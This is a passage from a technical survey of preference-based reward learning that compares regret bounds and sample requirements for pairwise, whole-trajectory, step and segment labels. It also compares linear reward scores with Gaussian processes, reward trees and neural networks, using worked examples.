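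2. Keep every policy that may still be the best. A policy with mean features μ stays if ŵ·(μ − μ′) + γu(μ, μ′) ≥ 0 for every other policy's μ′, where γ sets the width of the confidence interval.
3. Among the policies that stay, run the two with the largest u(μ, μ′).
4. Record which trajectory the person prefers, and add (μ − μ′)(μ − μ′)ᵀ to V.

For example, suppose the tray robot can follow A, with features (4, 2), follow B, with (3, 0), or stop after one step, with (1, 0). Let ŵ = (1, −0.6), let V have 20 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let γ = 2. B scores 3, A scores 2.8 and stopping scores 1. Stopping trails B by 2, which is more than the allowance for uncertainty of 2 × 0.45 = 0.9, so the algorithm drops it. A trails B by 0.2, which is within its allowance of 1.8, so the algorithm keeps it. After the robot runs A and B, u for this pair falls from 0.92 to 0.68. Once only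 one policy remains, the robot runs it against itself, which gives it no new information but doesn't sacrifice any score.

When the robot can choose which trajectories to compare, uncertainty about a policy is a reason to keep it as a candidate, because the robot can test it. A pessimistic learner with a fixed set of comparisons instead penalizes a policy for uncertainty.

### What the regret bounds promise

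Let W be the limit on the length of the weights, B the limit on the length of the trajectory features, and κ the reciprocal of the smallest slope of σ. Theorem 1 of Pacchiano and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T rounds is at most

(4κβ + 2α) √[2dT log(1 + TB/(κd))].

Both β and α grow as √d, up to logarithmic factors, so the regret grows roughly as d√T. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore doubles the total regret and halves the average regret per round. Known lower bounds for related problems also grow as d√T, so little improvement is possible in the dependence on d and T. The factor κ is a bigger concern because it grows exponentially with the largest possible score gap, as in the bound for a fixed set of comparisons.

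The constants are also large, since α alone equals 20BW√[d log(T(1 + 2T)/δ)]. With two features, W = B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound stays above the largest possible loss for about the first three million rounds. The theorem therefore describes how the loss grows in the long run but gives no useful estimate of how many comparisons a robot needs.

Theorem 1 does not contain the number of states. With known dynamics, the learner can compute each policy's mean features exactly, and the only unknowns are the d weights. If it also has to learn the dynamics, it must estimate the mean features from experience. The algorithm then adds a bonus for each state and action on a policy's path, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits. These bonuses widen the set of policies that may be best and steer the robot towards places it has rarely seen. According to Theorem 2, the regret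 is then of order

κd√T + H^(3/2) √(|S||A|dTH) + H|S| √(|A|dTH),

up to logarithms, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

The paper's abstract states both bounds differently from the theorems. For known dynamics it gives SHd log(T/δ)√T, although the bound in Theorem 1 has no factor S and depends on the horizon H only through B. The S may be an older symbol for the limit on the weights, since the paper uses it that way elsewhere. For unknown dynamics the abstract gives (√d + H² + |S|)√(dT) + √(|S||A|TH), which is much smaller than the bound in Theorem 2. With 64 states, four actions, 50 steps and three features, the abstract's bound is about 4,600√T, whereas the last two terms of Theorem 2 alone come to about 148,000√T. The figures here are otherwise based on the theorems.

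Neither theorem gives a way to carry out steps 2 and 3 in a reasonable time. With non-additive features, the policies to be compared may depend on the whole history. In a task with two states, two actions and three steps, there are 64 deterministic policies that use only the current state and the step number. The same task has 42 possible histories, so there are more than four trillion (2⁴²) deterministic policies that can use the history. Even with additive features, dynamic programming does not find the two policies that lie farthest apart, because that problem is not one of maximising a reward.

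### Drawing weights at random

Posterior sampling avoids this search. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller et al., 2019), the learner keeps a probability distribution over the rewards and the dynamics. To choose each of the two policies, it draws a model from this distribution and plans as if that model were true. It then runs both policies and updates the distribution with the observed transitions and the person's answer.

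With the four weight vectors from before, a draw of (1, 0) makes the tray robot follow A, and a draw of (1, −1.5) makes it follow B. While the weights are uncertain, the two draws often lead to different trajectories, which gives an informative comparison. As evidence for a penalty above 0.5 accumulates, both draws increasingly lead to B, and the robot rarely makes a bad run.

Each draw requires only ordinary planning, but only because this method assumes additive features. Its guarantee is also weaker. Pacchiano and colleagues describe it as showing that average regret eventually goes to zero, with no bound for a given number of rounds.

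Wu and Sun (2023) obtained both a regret bound and a polynomial running time by adding random noise to the learner's estimates. Their result covers linear Markov decision processes, in which the transition probabilities and rewards are both linear in known features. Their algorithm also limits the number of comparisons it requests.

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) instead bounds the simple regret, the shortfall of the policy that the learner finally recommends. This measure excludes bad runs during learning, so it suits a robot that practises in a laboratory before anybody relies on it. The learner again draws rewards and dynamics at random for two policies, but it begins with an existing set of comparisons, and the bound depends on how likely those data are to yield a nearly optimal policy already. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference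 Optimization*, presents an algorithm of this type that also models how competent the people behind the existing comparisons were. He describes its guarantees as the first on simple regret for preference-based reinforcement learning. The 2026 bound of Shi and colleagues, which allows for several biased sources, still includes the loss in every round.

### Answers that carry more than one bit

A sentence can convey more than the single bit of a pairwise choice. Someone who watches the tray robot and says "stay farther from people" names both a feature and a direction. With five features and two directions, there are ten such remarks, so each could carry up to 3.3 bits.

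Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, turn sentences into feature differences. They first collect pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence that describes how the second differs from the first. The difference need not be an improvement. One network converts a trajectory into features Φ, and a language model converts a sentence into a vector ψ of the same length. Training maximizes σ(ψ·ΔΦ) for matching pairs and sentences, so that ψ points in the direction of the feature change the sentence describes.

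To learn a person's preferences, the robot then shows one trajectory and asks for a remark, which it treats as a set of comparisons. An imagined trajectory with features Φ + ψ is preferred to the one shown. It is also preferred to the trajectories that other remarks would have produced, because the person could have made those remarks but didn't. Yang and colleagues fit a neural network to these comparisons, but their implications are easier to see with a linear score. Suppose "stay farther from people" corresponds to (0, −1) and "get farther" to (1, 0). The first remark is then evidence that −w₂ > 0 and that −w₂ > w₁, which means that removing one close step raises the score more than adding one metre does.

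The second inference can be wrong because the learner's comparisons don't account for how far each feature falls short of its value in the best trajectory. If the robot has already crossed the whole room, nobody will ask it to get farther, however much they value progress. The simulated people in the experiments behave this way because they tend to comment on the feature whose shortfall, multiplied by its weight, is largest.

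In two simulated robot-arm tasks, the robot nevertheless learned the true preferences faster from the remarks than from pairwise choices. Just moving to a better trajectory after each remark did less well. Without a memory of earlier remarks, the robot could cycle among good trajectories and never reach the best one.

Ten people then tried both kinds of feedback on a real robot arm that had to take a spoon off a hook without passing over a pan. They each gave 20 remarks and 20 comparisons, and half the people started with remarks. After every five answers, they rated the robot's current best trajectory. Their ratings were on average 23.9 per cent higher with remarks. Each remark also took 11.3 per cent less time than a comparison, typing included, because people had to watch only one trajectory.

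| Judged satisfactory by | Remarks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

This study chose trajectories at random for both methods, so it does not show whether remarks would beat well-chosen comparisons. The robot also needed 321 recorded trajectories and 496 sentences, prepared in advance, to interpret the remarks, and it cannot interpret a remark about an object missing from that data.

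Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, used information gain to choose which trajectories people would comment on. Their program shows the trajectory for which it is most uncertain what the person will say but expects the person to be confident. To calculate this, it assumes a linear score over the learned features, although a neural network learns the final reward. When the researchers also used the linear weights as the final reward, the results fluctuated from one answer to the next and were worse overall. In a further study with ten people, choosing trajectories by information gain raised the average rating by 8.31 per cent compared with choosing them at random.

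## Labels on whole trajectories against labels on steps

A remark or a comparison gives the learner one answer about a whole run. A person could instead label every step, which takes H answers for a run of H steps but shows where the run went right or wrong. This choice doesn't depend on whether the score is linear. The tray robot's score is a sum of step rewards, but a person comparing runs A and B reacts only to the totals, 2 and 3.

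### One verdict per run

In the once-per-episode feedback of Chatterji and colleagues, a person says whether a single run succeeded. The probability of a yes is σ(w·Φ(τ)), which depends on the run's own score rather than on a difference between two scores. A feature with the same value in every run, which would cancel in a comparison, therefore affects the answer. If all runs of the tray robot last four steps, a penalty for each step makes yes answers rarer. But a stricter standard for success also makes them rarer, so a learner that must estimate that standard too cannot identify the step penalty, as with comparisons.

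Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* that the algorithms of Chatterji and colleagues either need too much computation or have regret that grows as K^(2/3) over K runs. The regret of their own practical algorithm grows as √K, which is smaller by a factor of 4.6 after 10,000 runs, ignoring constants. Part of the gain comes from a different objective. Their learner maximises the expected score instead of the expected share of yes answers, so ordinary planning applies.

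Elahi and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a grade from 0 to G − 1. Each grade i has its own weight vector w_i and occurs with probability

e^(w_i·Φ(τ)) / Σ e^(w_j·Φ(τ)),

where the sum runs over all grades j. With two grades, this is the yes-or-no model with w = w₁ − w₀. A choice among five grades can carry up to 2.3 bits instead of one, but the learner then has five vectors to fit. Elahi and colleagues prove that the regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of runs, assuming that a matrix similar to Σ is invertible. As they define it, this matrix never is, because adding the same vector to every w_i changes no probability. Fixing w₀ at zero would remove that freedom.

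### What a single total costs

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate the cost for a fixed set of n trajectories. Each step reward lies between 0 and 1, and each trajectory has one label between 0 and H whose average equals the sum of its step rewards. Their algorithm, OPAC, repeats two moves:

1. Find a step reward and a value function that roughly fit the labels and Bellman's recursion. Among those that fit, favour the pair that makes the current policy look worst compared with the recorded actions.
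2. Raise the probability of the actions that have high values under this pessimistic evaluation.

Let C be the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes some action in some state and how often the recorded policy did so at the same step. If the candidate functions are rich enough, OPAC trained on n trajectories loses at most about H²√(C/n) compared with the best policy. It therefore needs at most about H⁴C/ε² trajectories to keep the loss within ε.

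Ren and Xie also prove that no method can improve on H⁴/ε² in general, even with C no larger than 2. Their proof uses a chain of H steps with a single state at each step, so actions do not affect where the robot goes. At each step, one of two actions has a mean reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2, and the learner does not know which is which. The recorded policy chooses between them by coin flip. The label is either H or 0, and the probability of H is the run's total reward divided by H.

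Suppose the chain has ten steps and Δ = 0.1. Correcting one wrong action raises the expected total by 0.1, but the noise around that increase depends on whether the labels are on whole trajectories or on steps.

| Label | Effect of one action | Standard deviation | Trajectories needed on the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 for each step | 0.1 | 0.5 | about H²/ε² |
| Sum of ten such labels | 0.1 | 1.6 | about H³/ε² |
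| 0 or 10 for the run | 0.1 | 5 | about H⁴/ε² |

The last row is Ren and Xie's bound, and the same calculation with less noise gives the other two rows. Step labels save a factor of H² on this chain. One factor of H comes from summing the noise of all the steps, and the other from the label being able to take only the two extreme values.

The gap is narrower over tasks in general, because an earlier result shows that learning from step labels can require at least about H³/ε² trajectories. Learning from one label per trajectory requires H times as many trajectories, or gives √H times the loss with the same number. Since step labeling uses H labels per trajectory, the two approaches may need about the same number of labels. In that case, step labels are worthwhile mainly when trajectories are hard to collect and labels are easy to collect.

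These rates describe growth, not actual requirements. With 50 steps and 160,000 trajectories, the lower bound on the loss is only 0.006 out of a maximum total of 50.

### Few weights on a long chain

The chain has one unknown bit per step, so a linear score would need a separate feature for each step to describe it, making d equal to the horizon H. The tray robot has two weights regardless of how many steps it takes.

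To see what this changes, divide the H steps into d equal groups and let the right action be the same throughout each group. The learner now has d bits to find. If it has one group's bit wrong, its predicted total for a coin-flip run is typically off by about Δ√(H/d), because H/d errors of random sign partly cancel. The label's standard deviation is about H/2, so the learner needs on the order of

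n ≈ H² / (Δ²H/d) = dH/Δ²

trajectories to notice. If it cannot tell, it may lose about HΔ over the run. Setting this loss to ε gives Δ = ε/H, and therefore

n ≈ dH³/ε².

When d = H, this equals Ren and Xie's H⁴/ε². With three weights (d = 3) and 50 steps (H = 50), it is about 17 times smaller. The lower bound therefore does not apply to a score with a few fixed weights, for which the amount of data needed grows in proportion to d, as in the d/n bound for logistic regression.

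The horizon still matters, partly because the largest possible loss grows with the length of the run. Measuring the loss as a share η of the maximum total gives ε = ηH, and the requirement becomes dH/η², compared with H²/η² for the full chain.

The upper bound obscures the same distinction because its notation omits factors that depend on the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. The chain has 2^H candidates, so this logarithm is proportional to H.

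### Comparisons instead of totals

Ren and Xie extend OPAC to pairs of trajectories by replacing the squared error in the totals with the logistic loss. The bound keeps its factor of H²√(C/n) and gains another,

√(1 + 1/α), with α = (β²/2) × (slope of σ at βH),

where β again measures how consistently the person answers. The paper treats this factor as a constant of the comparison model, but it depends strongly on the horizon. With β = 1, it is about 11 for 4 steps, 210 for 10 steps and 10¹¹ for 50 steps, because σ is almost flat at the largest possible gap.

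Lowering the person's sensitivity avoids the exponential growth, but the factor still depends on H. If β shrinks as 1/H, the factor is about 3.2H, and the stated bound grows as H³ instead of H². Some of this growth may come from the proof, which uses one shared parameter to tune both the reward fit and the policy evaluation. Either way, the result does not establish that comparisons are as good as numerical totals on long runs.

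### When every step must succeed

So far the objective has been a sum over steps, and the penalty for having one label per trajectory instead of one per step has been a power of H. An all-success objective scores a run 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, and Ren and Xie show that the penalty can then be exponential. A mathematical argument fits this objective if one wrong line invalidates it.

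Their example uses the same chain, but now the right action always succeeds and the wrong one always fails. A coin-flip run of 20 steps contains no mistake about once in a million attempts. All other runs have the label 0, whether they contain one mistake or twenty, so they reveal almost nothing about any particular step. Ren and Xie prove that a learner with n runs must expect to lose at least

¼(1 − n·2^(1−H))

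on some version of the task, where the best policy scores 1. Bringing this below 1/8 takes more than 2^(H−2) runs, or about 262,000 for 20 steps.

A linear score that counts failures has the same best policy on this chain. If somebody reports the number of failures in each run, every report is a linear equation in the 20 unknown bits, and 20 coin-flip runs are nearly always enough to solve for them. Ren and Xie define a coefficient that captures the contrast:

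κ = (average squared difference in step rewards, summed over steps) / (average squared difference in run outcomes),

taken for the two candidate rewards that are hardest to tell apart. Consider two candidates that disagree about k steps of the chain. When the outcome is the number of failures, both averages equal k and the ratio is 1. With the all-success outcome, only two of the 2^H possible runs have different labels, and the ratio is k·2^(H−1). For 20 steps, κ is then about 10 million.

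The difficulty comes from a lack of information rather than from planning. The probability of finishing without a failure follows a Bellman-style recursion, in which the probability that the current step succeeds multiplies the value of what follows, so step labels would make the problem easy. The quality of the recorded runs also matters. If the recorded policy chose the right action 95 per cent of the time, 36 per cent of its 20-step runs would succeed, and a success label would be informative.

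Counting failures is not always an acceptable substitute for all-success. Suppose one policy has exactly one failure in every run, while another has none in half its runs and three in the rest. The first averages fewer failures, 1 against 1.5, but only the second ever completes a flawless run. A learner that uses the failure count as its score therefore picks the first policy, even for a person who cares only about flawless runs and so wants the second.

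Ren and Xie connect this objective to language models that solve mathematical problems, where developers train one model to judge another's reasoning. They cite Lightman and colleagues, who found in 2023 that labels on each line of a solution can work better than labels on the final answer. The exponential bound may explain this. Ren and Xie attribute another possible explanation to Jia and colleagues, which is that the problem lay in the algorithms used with final-answer labels. In theory, when a trajectory's reward is the sum of its step rewards, final-answer labels can do as well as line-by-line labels up to a factor that is a power of the horizon.

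### A learner that chooses its own runs

An active learner can seek out informative runs, so it might seem to need step labels less. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this is partly true. Their algorithm follows the policy with the highest plausible return and learns from one label per run. If d numbers describe the candidate functions, it needs about

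C_cov·d·H³/ε²

runs, where C_cov measures how well a single ideal dataset could cover the states and actions of all candidate policies. They scale total rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so the power of H does not compare directly with Ren and Xie's. A known algorithm with step labels needs fewer runs by a factor of about H. The same rate holds for Bradley–Terry comparisons, up to constants that depend on β, if the learner compares each exploratory run with a run of a fixed reference policy.

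The guarantee depends on C_cov being small. Without that condition, Chen and colleagues find an exponential gap between learning from step labels and learning from totals, even in two-step tasks with known transitions. Each step reward in these tasks is a non-linear function of a weighted sum of d features. About d²/ε² runs suffice with step labels, but any learner that sees only the total reward needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with d.

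Their proof shows that learning from the totals is as hard as a problem called a ReLU linear bandit, where the reward is zero below some threshold and rises linearly above it. A small example shows how a sum can create such a reward. At the first step the learner chooses a direction x, a vector of length 1 with d components, and at the second it has no choice. Let z = w·x, where w is an unknown vector of length 1. The first reward is z and the second is the larger of −z and −½. Their total is

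z + max(−z, −½) = max(0, z − ½).

A learner that receives the first reward can find w by linear regression after trying d independent directions. If it receives only the total, it gets zero unless x lies within 60 degrees of w, and each zero rules out only a small part of the remaining possibilities for w. The share of directions within 60 degrees of w is a quarter in three dimensions, about 1 per cent in 20 dimensions and about 0.01 per cent in 50 dimensions.

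Linearity prevents this. If both rewards were linear, their total would be too, and regression on totals would work whenever the trajectory features vary enough. The separation is therefore a concern for flexible rewards, not for the linear trajectory score.

### Labels on parts of a run

Labelling segments is a compromise between one label per run and one per step. Du and colleagues divide each run of H steps into m equal segments and study two kinds of label. The first is a thumbs up or down, where the probability of a thumbs up is σ of the segment's summed reward. If step rewards lie between −r and r, the regret bound they prove contains the factor e^(Hr/(2m)), and they show that no algorithm can avoid nearly the same exponential growth. For a run of 20 steps with r = 1, the factor is about 22,000 with one segment and about 2.7 with ten.

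| Segments per run | Factor in the regret bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 148 |
| 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1.6 |

This is again because σ is nearly flat at large values. Runs with totals of 10 and 8 both get a thumbs up more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If each run consists of ten equal segments, the segments have totals of 1 and 0.8, and get a thumbs up 73 and 69 per cent of the time.

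Splitting helps less, or even hurts, when totals are small. If a run is worth either 1 or 0, a single label on the whole run is positive with probability 0.73 or 0.5, respectively. With two half-run labels, those probabilities are 0.62 and 0.5 for each label, and the two labels together carry only a little over half as much information about the run's worth. The lower bound of Du and colleagues also includes a factor of √m, which works against the exponential gain. A designer should therefore split runs only until the typical segment no longer gets the same answer every time.

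Their second kind of label is the segment's total reward plus independent noise from each step. With these labels, they find that more segments barely help and that the best achievable regret does not depend on m. The reason is easiest to see in a run that repeats the same action in the same state ten times. The ten noisy step labels all measure one number, and their sum determines their average, so the separate labels add nothing. A learner that chooses its runs can look for ones that isolate the unknown rewards in this way.

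This is consistent with the disadvantage that Ren and Xie found. Du and colleagues hold the number of states and actions fixed as the run gets longer, so the same unknown rewards recur at many steps. On Ren and Xie's chain, every step brings a new state and a new unknown, and their label is noisier than a sum with independent errors. A linear score with a few weights resembles Du and colleagues' setting, provided the learner can obtain runs that separate the features.

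When the labels are comparisons, using shorter segments also keeps the difference between two segments' scores out of the flat part of σ. But people may judge segments by regret instead of summed reward.

### Right totals, wrong steps

Fitting the total reward of a trajectory does not test the rewards of individual steps, although the robot may act on those rewards one at a time. Suppose a run of 20 steps is labeled with a total of 1. A reward function that assigns the whole 1 to the first step fits this label perfectly, and so does one that assigns it to the last. A planner that discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step values the run at 1 under the first function and 0.14 under the second. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead from the start of the run misses the reward at the last step.

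Over complete, undiscounted runs the damage is limited. Let g(s,a) be the error in the learned reward of a step. Ren and Xie use an inequality that Jia and colleagues introduced:

(average of Σg under a new policy)² ≤ HC × (average of (Σg)² in the data).

Here C compares the new policy with the recorded one. For 20 steps and C = 2, a typical error of 0.1 in the recorded totals leads to an error of at most 0.63 in the new policy's expected total. This bound holds even though the best run on the coin-flip chain is about a million times as likely under the best policy as in the data. The inequality requires errors that add up over steps, so it gives no comparable bound for the all-success objective.

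Using the same few weights at every step also limits how a learner can divide credit among the steps. It cannot reward progress at the first step and ignore it at the last unless a feature distinguishes the two steps. It can still shift credit between features that always occur together.

Learners commonly fit the reward first and then search for a policy. Chen and colleagues show that this order can fail when the learner collects its own data, even if it explores optimistically with the fitted reward. With a mistaken reward, the learner may keep collecting runs whose labels do not reveal the mistake, and in the worst case no number of runs is enough. Their algorithm therefore chooses the reward and the value function together, favouring pairs with a high estimated return among those that fit the labels.

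## Linear scores against more flexible ones

A learned score can be wrong because the learner had too few answers, or because no weighted sum of the chosen features matches the person's preferences. More answers help only if the problem is a lack of data. Let L* be the average loss of a model that knows the person's true answer probabilities, L° the loss of the best linear score, and L̂ the loss of the linear score that the learner actually fitted, all measured on new answers about the same kinds of pairs. Then

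L̂ − L* = (L° − L*) + (L̂ − L°).

The term L° − L* is the misfit, which stays the same however many comparisons the learner collects. The term L̂ − L° is the estimation error, which shrinks with more comparisons and grows with the number of weights. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound with the same two parts for neural networks. A more flexible model usually has a smaller misfit and a larger estimation error.

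### Three preferences that a weighted sum misses

Non-linear preferences commonly have diminishing returns. Suppose the tray robot passes a bystander at a distance of x metres, the person values this distance at √x, and the detour lowers the score by 0.25 per metre. The person's score, √x − 0.25x, is highest at 4 metres. A linear score that replaces √x with cx changes by c − 0.25 for every metre, so the robot passes either as close to the bystander as it can or as far away as the room allows. Adding √x as a feature fixes this.

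Safety thresholds are another case. *Reward Learning with Trees*, a 2022 study of simulated aircraft by Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, uses a true reward that subtracts 100 at every step below an altitude of 50. A weight on altitude would reward a climb from 500 to 550 as much as one from 0 to 50. A feature that equals 1 below 50 and 0 above it fixes this, but the designer has to know the threshold.

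Finally, two features may matter only together. Someone may not mind a robot being fast or being near, but object to it being both at once. Suppose two runs each have one fast step and one near step, and these are the same step in only one of the runs. The features sum to (1, 1) in both runs, so a linear score ties them. So does any other function of the sums, however flexible, including their product. To tell the runs apart, the designer has to multiply "fast" by "near" at each step and then add up the products.

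### The price of more features

A designer who doesn't know which feature is missing could add every square and every product of two features. Ten features then become 65: the original ten, their ten squares and 45 products. Under the d/n rate for logistic regression, reaching the same error takes about 6.5 times as many comparisons if all else is equal. With 20 features, the total is 230 and the factor is 11.5.

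Adding features usually changes other things too. The new features can widen score gaps, which pushes answers into the flat part of σ. They also resemble the old ones. For example, a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a correlation of 0.97 with its own square, so the data provide little information about how to divide the weight between the two.

By a standard large-sample approximation, the estimation error is d/(2n) when the model is roughly right. Suppose the best linear score in ten features has a misfit of 0.05, and that adding either one well-chosen feature or all the squares and products would remove it. The total excess loss is then as follows.

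| Comparisons | 10 features | 10 plus the right one | All 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.075 | 0.028 | 0.163 |
| 550 | 0.059 | 0.010 | 0.059 |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.003 | 0.016 |

With fewer than about 550 comparisons, the ten-feature score predicts better than the 65-feature one, even though it is wrong. Adding the single right feature improves its predictions after about ten comparisons. Knowing which feature is missing therefore helps far more than using a fully flexible model.

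### What maximum likelihood settles on

When no weights fit the person, maximum likelihood still converges to something. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that it minimises a particular distance between the person's answer probabilities and the model's. For a pair that the person decides one way with probability p and the model with probability q, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

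p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The learner minimises the average of this loss over the compared pairs, so a pair that appears twice as often counts twice as much. The best linear score therefore depends on which pairs the designer asked about and how often.

For example, a person might gain 1 per metre, lose 1 for the first close step and lose another 3 for the second. Some comparisons differ only in metres, and these fix the linear score's weight on metres at 1. The others compare runs of equal progress that differ by one close step. Maximum likelihood sets the penalty per close step so that the average predicted probability on those pairs equals the average true probability.

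| Pairs that differ by one close step | Fitted penalty per close step |
|---|---|
| All compare none with one | 1.00 |
| Half compare none with one, half one with two | 1.67 |
| All compare one with two | 3.00 |

In the middle row, the average of σ(1) and σ(3) is 0.84, as is σ(1.67). The misfit over these pairs is about 0.05. A robot that uses this penalty refuses a first close step that would gain 1.5 metres, which the person would accept, and takes a second one for 2.5 metres, which the person would refuse. Even unlimited answers would not correct either decision. Basing the penalty on the square of the number of close steps would correct both, because the person's total penalties of 0, 1 and 4 equal that square. However, this square is not a sum over steps, so the planner would have to keep a running count.

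*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses a target that doesn't depend on how often people compared each pair. It converts every pair's answer probability to log-odds and fits scores to them by least squares, with equal weight on each pair. The same idea applied to the close steps gives a penalty of 2 whatever the mix of questions, but the robot would still make both wrong decisions.

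Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory on simulated comparisons. They trained neural networks on answers that followed the Bradley–Terry model, and on altered answers that no set of scores could reproduce but had the same best-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the target in both cases. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 0.028 for the Bradley–Terry answers and 0.066 for the altered ones.

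Pukdee and colleagues also fitted four linear heads to the same frozen features of a Llama language model, each using 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. They tested all four heads on the same questions from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. The head trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82.2 per cent of test pairs correctly, and the other three ranked between 74.0 and 78.4 per cent correctly. They attribute the gap partly to how well each dataset's pairs cover the differences that matter in the test. However, different people and programs labelled the datasets, so the heads may also have learned different preferences. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) warns of a systematic error in linear heads of this kind when the frozen features cannot express what people want.

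### Gaussian processes

Among the alternatives considered here, only the Gaussian process has been compared directly with a linear score. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, keep the trajectory features and replace the weighted sum with an unknown function f(Φ(τ)). They assume that trajectories with similar features probably have similar scores. Apart from a correction that fixes the score at one reference point, the assumed correlation between two scores is

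exp(−θ × squared distance between the feature vectors).

With θ = 1, it is 0.78 for trajectories half a unit apart and 0.02 for trajectories two units apart. Each answer changes the estimated scores of the two trajectories shown and, to a lesser extent, those of nearby trajectories. The program also computes the uncertainty in each score, so it can choose questions by information gain.

A linear score keeps rising as a feature moves away from the data, whereas a Gaussian process score returns to zero, the value assumed before seeing any data. The Gaussian process calculation uses a matrix with two rows for each answer. Bıyık and colleagues assume that the number of features is small.

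Their simulations covered a driving task with four features and a throwing task with two, each with up to 200 chosen questions and five repeats. When the true score was linear, the linear model learned faster and the Gaussian process caught up. When the true score was a quadratic polynomial, the Gaussian process predicted better, and the linear model's accuracy varied widely between repeats.

In the user study, ten people taught a real robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different values, and the robot learned from 15 answers per method. It used only the speed and angle of the shot as features.

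| Model | Questions | Accuracy on new pairs | Rating of final shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Chosen | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Gaussian process | Chosen | 0.74 | 6.9 |

The task was hard for a linear score, which is always highest at an extreme speed and an extreme angle and so can never rank a shot at a target in the middle first. Adding the squares and product of the two features would have allowed a best shot in the middle, with five weights instead of two, but the study did not test this. Accuracy was also measured on only five test questions per person. Still, the result shows that a more flexible model need not require many more answers when there are only two features and the program chooses its questions well. With random questions, the Gaussian process predicted no better than the linear model.

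### Reward trees

A reward tree sorts each step into a group using yes-or-no tests on single measurements, such as whether the altitude is below 50. Each group, or leaf, has one reward. A trajectory's score is the sum, over all leaves, of the leaf's reward times the number of steps the trajectory spends there. This is still a linear trajectory score with additive features, but the learner chooses the features by deciding where to split.

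Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, fit the tree in stages:

1. Estimate one total score for each trajectory from the comparisons.
2. Divide each total equally among the trajectory's steps.
3. Set each leaf's reward to the average over the steps that fall in it.
4. Add the splits that best separate high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones, then prune splits that don't improve the fit enough to justify a larger tree.

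Suppose one four-step trajectory has a total of 4 and spends three steps in a leaf, while another has a total of 0 and spends one step there. Dividing each total equally gives 1 per step in the first trajectory and 0 in the second, so the leaf's average reward is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0)/4 = 0.75. Equal division is simple, but it gives credit to steps that merely accompany good behaviour.

Bewley and Lecue used 600 to 620 labels per task, about an hour of a person's time. When the labels were computed from the true reward, the resulting policies performed as well or nearly as well in four simulated tasks as policies trained on that reward. When the labels came from 62 people who judged the same recorded runs, the method worked for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum but failed in a maze and a driving task.

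The later aircraft study by Bewley, Lawry and colleagues compared trees with neural networks, using 1,000 error-free simulated comparisons and 30 features. Their measure scores a policy that plans with the true reward at 0 per cent and a random policy at 100 per cent, so lower is better and a negative value means a policy did better than the former. The table gives medians of ten repeats, and its trees are split to predict more comparisons correctly.

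| Task | True reward | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow another aircraft | Linear in three features | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Chase it | Three smooth terms and one threshold | −3.0% | 4.0% |
| Approach a runway | Eleven linear terms and four thresholds | 1.4% | 5.0% |

The tree did worst on the linear reward, probably because it has to approximate a slope with flat steps. To follow a straight line from 0 to 1 within 0.05, it needs ten leaves. For three such features together, it needs up to 1,000 leaves, while the trees in the study had about 20. It can represent a threshold with a single split. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap between trees and networks narrows as the reward becomes less linear, but say that three tasks are too few to establish this.

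The study had no linear baseline, although one would have been informative. The first reward is exactly linear in the features provided. The second becomes linear if one adds the distance from the ideal range and a flag for low altitude, and the third becomes linear if one adds four flags. A linear score with 30 to 34 weights could therefore have represented all three rewards exactly, provided the designer knew which features to add.

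### Neural networks that score each step

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) used a neural network for the reward when training simulated robots and game-playing agents from comparisons of short clips. The network's output for each step replaces w·φ(s,a), and the rest of the model stays the same. The network can learn thresholds and products within a step on its own, but it cannot express effects across steps unless the state includes the necessary memory.

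The number of parameters is a poor guide to how many comparisons a network needs. The networks in the aircraft study had more than 70,000 parameters. For 1,000 comparisons, the formula d/(2n) would give an estimation error above 35, while random guessing has a loss of only 0.69. Yet the networks performed almost as well as the true reward. The formula assumes many more comparisons than parameters, and training tends to find smooth functions long before it uses all of a network's flexibility.

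Luo and colleagues give a theoretical rate that depends on the smoothness of the true reward instead. In their analysis, the squared error of the learned reward shrinks at least as fast as

n^(−β/(d + 2β)),

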